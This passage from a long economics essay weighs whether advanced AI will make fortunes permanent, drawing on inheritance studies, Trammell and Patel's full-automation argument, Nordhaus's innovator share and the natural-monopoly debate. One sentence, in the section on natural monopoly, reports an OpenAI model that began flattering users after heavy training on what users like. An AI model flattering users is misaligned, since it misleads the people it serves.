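Rules can also lower $b$. Bowles and Fochesato report that more than two-thirds of 83 hoe-farming societies have no convention of leaving property to one's own children. The property often goes back to the wider lineage instead. Among the Tandroy, cattle herders in Madagascar, lavish funeral feasts use up much of what a rich family might have passed on. Bowles (2017) counts taxes on bequests among the practices that affect transmission in the same way.

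### Shares in companies

Company shares are easy to inherit for most of the same reasons as herds. Livestock lasts, accumulates and changes hands easily, and in good conditions it breeds, so large herds can grow faster than small ones, according to *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia*. A share can pass to an heir by will and keep paying dividends even if the heir knows nothing about the business. The heir can also sell it and spread the money over hundreds of companies. Herders spread their risk in a similar way by leaving some of their animals with other families, so that disease in one herd doesn't ruin them.

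The 2009 study includes one kind of share. In Lamalera, an Indonesian fishing village, households own stakes in the boats that hunt sea mammals, and the $b$ for those stakes was only 0.12. This is a single estimate from 121 people, with a wide margin of error, but it suggests that dividing an asset into shares isn't enough to make it pass down a family. Perhaps a stake in a boat isn't worth much without a crew, which would make whaling partly labour-limited.

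A software company also needs a crew, and it pays many of them very well. Its income therefore goes partly to workers, whose skills are hard to bequeath, and partly to shareholders, who can easily bequeath their shares. As a hypothetical example, let $b$ be 0.2 for skills and 0.7 for shares. If shares have a weight of 0.3 in people's livelihoods, the overall $b$ is 0.35 and the long-run variance is 1.14 times the shock variance. If machines take over much of the work and the weight of shares rises to 0.8, the overall $b$ is 0.60 and the long-run variance is 1.56 times the shock variance, before allowing for any increase in the shocks. Bowles presumably has this shift in mind when he calls the ox and plough a "Neolithic robot" in the Santa Fe Institute's article. Nobody can yet measure $b$ for shares in AI companies, because the companies are younger than a generation.

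Bowles and his co-authors were more hopeful in 2009. They speculated that a knowledge-based economy might become less hereditary because it relies on skills and contacts, though they thought the result would depend on institutions. In a talk that the economist Brad DeLong summarises in *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality* (2026), Bowles explains how patents and copyrights could prevent this. It is naturally hard to stop others from using knowledge, but these laws turn it into property that people can trade and leave to their heirs. The summary compares this to slavery, which is an exaggeration, since a patent expires and leaves its inventor free. Still, in both cases a legal rule creates heritable wealth from something that parents could otherwise pass on only imperfectly.

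### Who chooses the technology

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people with power choose which technologies to develop and how to use them, and that they mostly choose what suits them. They also argue that better machines do not inevitably raise everyone's wages. Wages rise only if employers need more workers once the machine arrives and the workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. A machine that only replaces people does not increase the demand for labour. The cotton gin made American planters want more workers, but those workers were enslaved and could claim nothing, so slavery spread while the planters got rich.

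According to the book, most workers in Britain gained little from the first decades of the factory system. Wages rose later, when new industries needed more people and when unions and wider voting rights gave workers some power against employers. The historical argument is weak here because both changes came in roughly the same period, so competition for workers could also have caused nearly all of the rise.

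Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, develops the general idea further with a framework for the ways a society could divide its resources, using either its current technology or others it could choose. Even quite small differences between societies can have large effects on where they end up in periods of disruption, and Acemoglu sees a parallel between European colonialism, the spread of industry in the nineteenth century and decisions about AI today. He and James Robinson also wrote *Foundations of Social Inequality* (Robinson and Acemoglu, 2009), a commentary that *Science* published alongside the 2009 study. In it they call institutions "a powerful and autonomous force" that shapes technology as much as technology shapes them.

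If starting differences matter that much, AI's effects depend on when it arrives. The economist Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, thinks the damage would very likely have been limited if AI had come to the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and the government enforced antitrust law. But he says wealth in America is now far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He sees this concentration as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour the rich, such as low taxes on capital. As in the Sumba buffalo feasts, wealth buys power that brings in more wealth.

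No one can test Krugman's thought experiment, and people disagree about what kept mid-century fortunes small. If Graham is right that giant corporations kept them small, an AI built in the 1950s might have belonged to IBM. Krugman also allows that AI could provoke a backlash against the very rich, in which case the initial inequality would partly correct itself.

### Whether technology comes first after all

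A defender of the leverage view can reasonably reply that technology determines which assets exist to be inherited. No inheritance law could have produced a software billionaire in 1500. Bowles and Fochesato seem to concede much of this. In their account, the plough could have raised inequality well before a political elite took control, and states and slavery then made the inequality last.

Technology may even produce the rules. Dow and Reed (2023), in *The economics of early inequality*, model a region where the people on the best land can keep newcomers out only once enough of them live there. A better technology feeds more people, so the population grows until average food per person returns to where it started. By then, the best sites have enough people to defend them. If the population grows further, the people on those sites begin to hire outsiders, and need to pay them only what they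 could get on the poor land that remains open. In this model, a better tool creates an elite even though no one was especially good at using it, and the average person ends up no better fed.

Institutions can also come before the technology. Bowles and Fochesato point out that where custom obliges people to share whatever food they bring in, they have little reason to farm or store grain, even in places where both would be worthwhile. Technology can make a valuable asset possible, but someone owns it only if a rule makes it theirs. Company shares are a legal invention, and no owner collects the profits from the free operating system Linux, because its licence lets anybody copy it.

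Bowles also plays down technology because he finds that the wealth Gini rose to around 0.7 in the Bronze Age and has shown no clear trend since, despite everything people have invented. DeLong finds this hard to believe, and suggests that the Gini may be the wrong measure if it doesn't reflect such enormous changes. It almost certainly is for the largest fortunes, because one person's wealth barely affects it. Households in general could be about as unequal as they were in the Bronze Age even if the richest person is now far richer.

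Even if technology does come first, the best operator won't necessarily gain the most. Heirs have often been worse at running the estate or company than the person who built it. They can hire managers, but they have to choose good ones and supervise them. An AI system that managed a business as well as its founder would remove most of that disadvantage, and $b$ would rise without any change in the law.

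## The view that AI removes the old limits on concentration

An heir with a good AI manager would still need people for most other jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks the big change comes when that need disappears too. Two arguments support the idea that wealth would then keep concentrating with nothing to stop it, and either could be right even if the other is wrong. The first is that if machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the owners of machines rather than to workers. The second is that if an owner's progress increases more than proportionally with size, the largest owner will get further and further ahead of its rivals.

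### Too many hammers

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow over generations until a war or some other shock interrupts it. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

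Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past because a worker can use only so many tools. A third hammer is less use to a carpenter than the first two, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each carpenter earns more. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis gets richer, but if all the owners keep digging until water is plentiful, its price falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and the gain goes to the people who drink it.

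How far this correction goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. Capital here means everything productive except labour. Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity is constant. With capital $K$, labour $L$ and a weight $a$ on capital, output is

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

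If competition pays each machine and each worker what the last one adds to output, then

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

Suppose capital's weight is one third and the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour. The capital share is then 33% whatever the elasticity. Now let capital grow a hundredfold while labour stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's is ½ × 1/100, or 0.005, and the capital share is about 0.5%. At an elasticity of 2, $\rho$ is ½, the ratio is ½ × 10, or 5, and the capital share is about 83%.

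| | At the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |
| Capital share | 33% | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| Total income of owners | 0.33 | 0.007 | 1.55 | 13.3 |
| Total wages | 0.67 | 1.49 | 3.09 | 2.67 |

If the number of machines grows a hundredfold, their owners earn 98% less from them when the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, but 40 times as much when it is 2. With an elasticity of 2, wages also quadruple, even though the labour share falls from 67% to 17%. Workers could therefore get much richer even if the argument is right, and Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high.

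Most estimates put the elasticity below 1 so far. Trammell and Patel add that the capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%, despite an enormous build-up of capital. Inventors have also mostly worked on saving labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. The leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for a long time, but if machines could already multiply without much human help, each better machine should have permanently raised the growth rate.

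The correction fails under what they call full automation, in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots can then swing the extra hammers, and other robots can build those robots. No industry has reached that point yet. In a June 2026 conversation on Patel's podcast, Trammell said that even American computers and electronics have a capital share of only about 50% once you count the labor along the whole supply chain, including the work that went into the machines and parts. Data from today's economy therefore can't show directly what happens under full automation.

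### Who owns the machines

Capital already belongs to relatively few people. In Trammell and Patel's figures, the American Gini for income before redistribution is 0.42 and the Gini for wealth is 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets and capital's share of income rose to 100%, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

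Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because people do not hold the same mix. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ageing house in Kansas City is no use to a robot factory. Most of its value is in the building and the neighbours, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Companies own the capital that automation would make more productive, and shares in companies are far more concentrated:

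| American households, by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

These numbers would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 even if everyone within each group held the same amount. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

Private companies, whose shares the public can't buy, are owned by even fewer people, and many of the new AI companies are private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to know-how and other intangible assets, which are hard for outsiders to value and can lose some of their value if the firm explains them in public. Large investors can afford to investigate such a firm and small savers can't, so large investors will pay more for its shares.

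If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, the income Gini would settle at a very high level, perhaps 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel don't expect the distribution of wealth to settle under full automation, because people save different amounts. Suppose two equally rich families live entirely off their investments, and one saves 90% of its income while the other saves half. At a return of 5% a year, the thriftier family is 1.8 times as rich as the other after 30 years. At 20%, it is eight times as rich. Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5%. Today, heavy saving by the rich limits the gap by pushing down returns and pushing up wages, but under full automation it would no longer do so.

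The rich also tend to earn higher returns, because they can pay for better managers and invest in private companies during their years of fastest growth. At present, much of the gain from that growth goes to founders and early employees, who were often not rich before, so the list of the wealthiest people keeps changing. Graham's count of self-made billionaires measures this turnover. Once AI systems can found and run companies, the gains will go only to investors.

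Heirs could still squander their inheritance, although trusts can prevent this, and a family that lost its fortune this way could never earn it back. In the equation that Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues used for farmers and herders, $b$ would rise towards 1, or above 1 if larger fortunes kept earning more.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average over roughly the past 75 years, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, poor countries could not catch up this way, and income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

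### What Trammell and Patel have to assume

Full automation has to cover what people want as well as what they need. Robots could play football, but people may still want to watch humans do it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that if people tire of machine-made goods quickly enough, they will spend a growing share of their money on human performers, and labour's share of income could rise towards 100%.

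He doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep creating new things for people to want. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now. Nobody else makes Coca-Cola, but people found other drinks they liked. Still, on Patel's podcast he called the effect of automated supply chains on the overall capital share "ambiguous", a much weaker claim than the essay's prediction that the share will rise to 1.

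Capital also has to keep growing for its share of income to keep rising. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that the share can stop rising well short of 100%. An elasticity above 1 raises the share only while owners are adding machines, and they will stop when the next machine earns less than its depreciation plus the return savers want for waiting.

Suppose, in the worked example, that one unit of capital costs as much as the economy's initial yearly output. At an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on another unit starts at 33% and falls towards a floor of 11% as capital grows. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want 3% after that loss, the return always exceeds the 8% required, so capital grows for ever. If the two together come to 20%, capital stops growing after increasing about sixfold, and its share of income reaches 56%.

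Albrecht thinks a depreciation rate of 30% is plausible for advanced AI hardware, because each new model makes the last one obsolete. At that rate, growth in the example would hardly begin. Trammell and Patel could answer that the same progress makes each new machine more productive, which raises the floor too. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. It is therefore much safer to predict that owners will get a much larger share than to predict that they will get everything. But if share ownership stayed as narrow as it is in America now, even a capital share of 70% or 80% would make incomes far more unequal.

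The remaining assumptions are political. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi lists several that the essay mostly leaves unstated, including that humans keep owning most of the capital and that governments respect property claims of any size. He agrees that the conclusion follows if they all hold, but he finds the resulting world hard to believe. AI systems that could own property might end up with most of it, and a democracy would probably tax or confiscate such extreme fortunes.

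Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, because there would be less need to reward hard work, though owners could move their capital abroad to escape a tax. They want a steep tax on capital, and their forecast assumes there isn't one. Like the inheritance view, it therefore depends on rules that protect large fortunes.

### When the leader pulls away

The economy Trammell and Patel describe could have thousands of very rich owners. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains in *Balance of power* (December 2025) why one company or state might outgrow all the others. If an organisation with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice as much progress, its lead widens, for example from 2 times its rival's resources this year to 2.02 times next year.

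Suppose a rival starts the year with 100 units of resources and grows to 110, while the leader starts with 200. If the leader makes twice the rival's progress, it gains 20 and still has twice as much as the rival. To end the year with 2.02 times as much, it needs 222.2 units, so it must make 2.22 times the rival's progress with twice the resources.

If the ratio grows at a rate $g$ each year, the time it takes to double is

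$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

A 2 to 1 lead that grows 1% a year becomes 4 to 1 in about 70 years. At 10% a year, it takes a little over 7 years. Over 70 years, a leader's founder may die, a new technology may make its factories worthless, or it may lose a war. Seven years leaves much less time for any of this to happen.

Faster overall growth also widens the lead sooner, even if the advantage of size is no bigger than before. Suppose AI lets the rival double its resources every year instead of adding 10%, and the leader still makes 2.22 times as much progress as the rival. The ratio between them then rises from 2 to 2.11 in the first year, and at that pace the lead doubles in 13 years.

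Large organisations have existed for a long time without any of them taking over the world, and Buterin credits two forces for this. The first is that size makes organisations inefficient. Big organisations waste effort on internal communication and on departments that work against each other, much as the factory owner had to hire managers to watch the foremen. The second is diffusion, in which a technology, and control over it, spreads from its first holders to others. Employees take their know-how to new jobs, competitors take products apart to see how they work, and poorer countries learn from the richer ones they trade with.

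Even slow diffusion can keep a rival from falling further behind. In the first example, the leader makes 22.2 units of progress in a year. If the rival copies a twentieth of that, it finishes with 111.1 units instead of 110, and the ratio of leader to rival stays at 2. If it copies a tenth, the ratio falls to 1.98.

Buterin thinks automation makes size less inefficient, because an owner can run a huge operation with far fewer people to coordinate. It probably also slows diffusion, since fewer employees means fewer people who can leave with what they know. Closed products slow it further. Someone who bought a loom could take it apart and build another, but someone who uses an AI system over the internet receives only its answers, while the system stays on the company's computers. More people can therefore use the technology without gaining control over it. Buterin's remedies are mostly ways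 to restore diffusion.

His argument holds only if a whole organisation's returns keep rising more than proportionally with its size, year after year, and rivals copy very little. The figure of 2.02 is only an illustration. If the true figure is 1.99, the same arithmetic slowly closes the gap. The argument doesn't require full automation, or even an elasticity above 1. One company could pull away from its competitors while workers as a whole kept 60% of national income.

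### People without capital

Rudolf, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, is more concerned with everyone who isn't an owner. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the argument and responds to it. The argument is that once AI can do all work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by being good at a job or having a clever business idea. AI also gives everyone about equally good investment advice, so all fortunes grow at about the same rate. Whoever is rich at the transition stays rich, and so do their descendants.

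Rudolf's reason is that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far surpassed it. Rich people often can't tell who is talented, and the most talented people may not want to work for them. An AI that does research can be copied, so anyone who can pay for the computers can have the best one, and a brilliant competitor with little money no longer has an advantage. This is nearly the reverse of the leverage view.

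If returns were equal, inequality would stay constant instead of growing, which corresponds to a $b$ of 1 with no shocks in the inheritance equation. Trammell and Patel predict a widening gap because they expect the rich to save more and earn more. Rudolf also expects large gaps to open just before the transition, when owners of the right AI shares could make fortunes that would then become permanent.

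The other half of Rudolf's argument is about governments. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed educated, healthy and fairly free citizens to be strong, because citizens do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. This gave states a reason to look after them. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason disappears, and citizens can no longer put pressure on the state by going on strike. Rudolf thinks they could still avoid poverty. In the best case, society would be something like Norway with AI in place of oil, but much richer, more unequal and more static.

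Norway doesn't fit the argument well, because its government shares the oil money widely even though producing the oil takes few workers. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its citizens still work and vote. Rudolf has to assume that governments look after people mainly because they need them, and that laws and habits from an earlier time would wear away once governments no longer needed people.

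According to the Astral Codex Ten post, it is pretty likely that governments would step in, since voters might be much less tolerant of immortal, unemployed billionaires than of today's entrepreneurs. It also argues that large families probably wouldn't break up the fortunes. If every heir has four children and a generation lasts 30 years, a fortune has to grow by only 4.7% a year for each descendant to be as rich as the founder. Investors in a fully automated economy would probably earn much more than that.

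### What might make AI different from earlier machines

People have predicted that machines would make workers unnecessary, and so far they have been wrong. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, gives four reasons why the prediction might come true with AI. He presents the worst outcomes as a tail risk, meaning they are unlikely but bad enough to prepare for.

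- AI automates thinking. Looms and steam engines replaced muscle, which was never where humans excelled, and people moved into jobs that needed more intelligence. If AI is better at those too, there may be no higher rung to climb to.
- A single AI system can do many kinds of work, whereas a power loom could only weave. Workers who lose one job may find that the same system has taken the next one.
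- AI companies can sell to the whole world from one place. Software companies already do this, but in Carvalho's account AI companies would be supplying a large part of the world's thinking labour, which nearly every other business needs.
- Governments see AI as a matter of national security in peacetime as well as in war. They may therefore help the leading companies, exempt them from ordinary rules and limit competition.

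The first of these matters most for the historical argument, because only it could end the need for workers. It also depends on AI having no lasting gaps in its abilities. If people remain better at even a few kinds of work that others badly want, some of the old pattern could survive.

Carvalho then describes three ways the damage could grow. One is that AI companies could use their market power to take the profits of businesses that depend on them. For example, once a firm has laid off its accountants and rebuilt its operations around an AI system, the supplier can raise the price because the firm cannot easily go back to its old way of working.

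The rich could also stop depending on everyone else. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and a butcher, and had to live among them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family has to employ people and sell cars before it can pay for food, clothes and a cook, and the state collects tax along the way. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make more robots, which would grow the food and cook it. Without wages or sales, the state would have almost nothing to tax.

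The third danger is that people might stop learning. If an AI system improves from beating half of programmers to beating 85% of them, teenagers have less reason to learn programming, so the next generation is easier to beat. This argument is the most speculative part of the paper, and Carvalho himself cites considerable evidence that AI currently makes workers in customer support, medicine and software more productive.

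The market power in this account depends on AI staying expensive to build and hard to copy. Carvalho thought AI much less certain to stay that way after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone could download R1, and it had apparently cost far less to develop than its American competitors. If capable AI turns out to be cheap, the companies that make it may earn very little from it. But owners would need workers even less, because cheap AI can replace them just as well as expensive AI can.

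## The view that competition passes most of the gain to everyone else

Cheap AI is roughly what the competition view predicts. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make, and one manufacturer designs a machine that cuts the cost to $6. At first it charges just under the old price and keeps almost the whole $4. Then a competitor takes the machine apart, or hires the engineer who designed it, and learns to make the shirt for $7, so the price drops to about $7. Once several manufacturers can make the shirt for $6, the price settles near $6. The first manufacturer loses its extra profit, and buyers save about $4 on every shirt.

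Patents, secrets and brand loyalty slow competitors down, so the innovator's share of the gain depends on how much of the saving it keeps at first and how quickly competitors take that away.

### Nordhaus's two per cent

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the savings from innovation innovators keep and how fast that advantage shrinks. Since company accounts leave out what customers gain, he worked from productivity and profits. When productivity rises, margins should widen if innovators keep the savings, and prices should fall if they don't. Using data for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators initially keep only about 7% of the savings. He judged that this advantage then shrinks by around 20% a year.

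The model is simple enough to work by hand. Let $a$ be the fraction the innovator keeps at first, $\lambda$ the rate at which it wears away, and $r$ the rate at which people discount future gains (after allowing for growth in sales). A permanent saving of $1 a year is worth $1/r$ to everyone together and $a/(r+\lambda)$ to the innovator, so

$$\text{captured share} = \frac{a\,r}{r+\lambda}$$

If innovators keep 7% of the savings at first and lose that share at 20% a year, a discount rate of about 9% reproduces Nordhaus's result of 2.2%. At a discount rate of 3%, their share would be only 0.9%, because buyers' savings in the distant future would count for more. At the 9% rate, an innovator who kept all the savings at first but lost them at the same 20% a year would get about 31%.

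Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators capture a tiny fraction.

The figure is an average over the whole business economy and probably understates the share a successful inventor keeps. Public research and ideas that nobody tried to sell also raise productivity, which adds to the total gain but not to anyone's profits. Many innovators fail, so the winners must do better than the average. The data also stop in 2001, when Google was three years old and Facebook didn't exist. Adjusting for all this would not raise the figure from 2% to 50%, but a company that is unusually hard to copy could keep a much larger share than the average.

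Even if Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2% is exactly right, it doesn't show that AI won't produce record fortunes, because a small share of a very large gain can still be a very large sum. Suppose AI permanently added a tenth to the world's yearly output, which is now about $110 trillion. At a 9% discount rate, the extra $11 trillion a year would be worth about $122 trillion today. If one company made the whole innovation and kept 2.2% of that, it would be worth some $2.7 trillion. A founder with 40% of the shares would have over $1 trillion, even though about 98% of the gain went to everyone else.

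The gain that passes to everyone else isn't split equally, either. The first buyers of a new technology are often businesses, which keep the savings until their own competitors force them to cut prices too.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Nordhaus's average won't apply to AI if competitors can't stay in the market. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) agree in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, and also see monopoly or near-monopoly in other parts of the AI supply chain. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib give the most detailed opposing argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026).

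A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of producing a quantity $Q$, this means

$$C(Q_1+Q_2) < C(Q_1)+C(Q_2)$$

Monopolies often form when starting up is expensive and each further unit is cheap, as with railways. AI seems to fit this pattern, because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. Network effects can also lead to a monopoly. A popular AI system collects more data from its users, which improves the system and attracts more users.

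Goldstein and Salib respond on costs that the size of the fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They estimate that OpenAI spent perhaps $1 billion training GPT-5 and spends around $5 billion a year running its models for users, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, one company could serve the market for $6 billion. Two would need $7 billion, because each has to train a model, and four would need $9 billion, which is still less than the revenue, so the market has room for all four.

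But $6 billion is less than $7 billion, so by the strict definition this is a natural monopoly. The example shows only that the waste from having competitors is affordable. It also leaves out research, which Goldstein and Salib mention as the likely reason that AI companies lose money. A company that stops doing research soon falls behind, so research should count as a fixed cost, and including it would leave room for fewer companies.

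Their comparison with a ping-pong ball factory has a similar weakness. Once the first factory is running at full capacity, a second firm can build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. But the owner of a trained model can increase its output by copying it onto more chips, without paying for the training again.

Their argument from imitation is stronger. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $595 million to match in six months and $125 million in two years. They point out that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, the railways wouldn't have been much of a monopoly.

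Imitators can save far more by accepting slightly worse performance. Doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes a thousand times more, a model 90% as good as the leader's needs only about 35% of the computing power, and one 80% as good needs about 11%. A competitor who waits six months and accepts the 90% model would pay roughly a fifth of what the leader paid.

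How much this helps buyers depends on what they use the model for. A slightly worse model is fine for summarising emails, but it may be nearly worthless for finding a flaw in a bank's software before an attacker with a better model does. As in the earlier pricing example, the leader can charge for its lead over the next best model, and a 10% difference in performance may make a much larger difference in value to the buyer.

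Goldstein and Salib argue that user data no longer create much of a network effect. Developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good practice problems. They add that too much training on what users like can make a model worse, citing an OpenAI model that began flattering users. They allow that data from real work could matter again, for instance if a model had to learn an electrician's trade by watching and directing people. They also expect customers to keep paying for several models that are good at different things, as people do with other products.

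Competition may last only if products differ, because companies with identical models would undercut each other until none got back what it spent on training. Goldstein and Salib think a little market power is therefore useful, since a company with a few months' lead can earn enough to pay for the next model before imitators catch up.

They describe a possible 2045 in which output has grown 10% a year to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year in revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery store's, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit. Wealth inequality may be lower than it is today.

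Even in this scenario, someone could well have a trillion-dollar fortune. If investors paid 25 times yearly profit for one of these companies, it would be worth $2.5 trillion, and an owner with 40% of it would have $1 trillion. Goldstein and Salib write that the companies would also be "immensely powerful", since so much of the economy would run on their systems. But the scenario may not last. If training a leading model by then cost more than $100 billion a year, a 1% margin wouldn't pay for it, and some of the four would drop out or raise their prices.

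### Where the value goes next

Goldstein and Salib discuss only the companies that make models, and they concede that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could take the surplus instead. People who doubt that AI fortunes will be permanent argue similarly that when something becomes cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce. If good legal work costs a few dollars, a rich company can no longer win in court by overwhelming a poorer opponent with paperwork, and the best law firms lose their high fees. The owners of what is still scarce, such as chip factories or power stations, gain. Owners of different kinds of capital then have opposing interests, which makes a single, stable class of AI owners less likely.

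That seems right about who loses, but it doesn't mean ordinary buyers win. Suppose an AI system does a job that is worth $10 to a customer. The electricity costs $1, the chip time costs another $1 to supply, and several companies offer equally good models, so they make no profit. If chipmakers compete as well, the job costs $2 and the customer keeps $8. If there is only one chipmaker, it can charge nearly $9 for the chip time, and the customer keeps almost nothing, however much the model companies compete.

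One supplier dominates the market for the machines that print advanced chips, and another dominates contract chipmaking. But high profits attract competitors, and Goldstein and Salib note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from the chip designer Nvidia. A bottleneck keeps its value only until somebody makes more of the scarce good or finds a substitute. Nobody can make more land or copper ore, so those could in principle stay profitable for much longer than chips.

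### What happened to the aristocrats

The Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of value moving elsewhere. Landed aristocrats were the richest people in Europe and had a great deal of political power, which should have put them in the best position to own the factories and railways. Yet a century or two later they were a minor part of the elite. If owning land didn't secure the new kind of capital for them, today's shareholders may not end up owning the AI economy.

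The mechanism is plausible. A landlord knew what a field would yield, so he could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He did not know what a cotton mill on the same field might earn, so the mill owner kept much of the surplus. Mill owners could reinvest their profits and grow without selling the landlord a stake.

Growth also dilutes old fortunes. Suppose an economy's capital doubles every 20 years. Each time, newcomers get a fifth of the new capital and existing owners get the rest in proportion to what they hold. After two centuries, the families who once owned everything own 35% of the capital, although they are about 357 times as rich as before. The result depends heavily on how much newcomers get. If they get only 1% of the new capital, the old families still own 95% of the total.

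Aristocrats seem to have lost their economic advantage slowly. *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) uses lists of the property that Swedish nobles left at death. In 1750 nobles were less than 0.5% of Sweden's population and held 29% of its private wealth. By 1900 their average advantage had shrunk, and a large minority were no richer than other Swedes, but the biggest fortunes still belonged to nobles. In Belgium, land fell from 60% of national wealth in 1846 to 20% in 1913, but nobles stayed in the economic elite. In England, 363 landowners, most of them titled, still held 24% of arable land in 1874.

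Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found that aristocratic fortunes began to decline only after the First World War. They found no link between the decline and the price of farmland, and aristocrats did about as badly as other rich people. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts peers' average wealth in today's money at over £20 million early in the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. Those figures leave out family trusts, where aristocrats may keep much of their money.

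So industry by itself did not ruin the old owners or spread wealth widely. New owners joined or replaced some of the old ones, but *Where Is the Middle Class* (Cummins, 2021) found that the richest 1% in England still held 73% of wealth in 1892, more than a century after the first cotton mills. Their share had fallen to 20% by 1992, after two world wars and decades of high inheritance taxes. Throughout the period, the median English person died with no significant wealth.

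The comparison also depends on newcomers having skills and ideas that the old owners can't easily buy. That was true of mill owners, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end that advantage.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that AI will change society more slowly than its abilities suggest. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and they want to reform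 the institutions involved.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Together with slow adoption, this would make it much harder for an early leader to keep the gains. Suppose competitors need a year to catch up with a leading company. If customers adopt the technology at a steady rate over ten years, most of them start using it when they already have a choice of suppliers, and only 1% of the first decade's use happens before competitors catch up. If all customers adopt it within one year, about 5% does.

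Slow change can also help the leader, because a hospital that took five years to reorganise around one AI system is tied to its supplier in the way Carvalho describes. But new companies have nothing to reorganise. If firms built around AI from the start can take customers from older ones, the economy could change much faster than the older firms do, except where a law or a clinical trial delays everyone.

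## Whether inequality rose from foraging to farming and early states

If the leverage view is right, inequality should have risen as tools improved. If the inheritance view is right, it should have stayed low until families had something worth handing down. The evidence comes mostly from modern hunting records, the floor plans of ancient houses and rough income estimates for old empires.

### How much hunters differ

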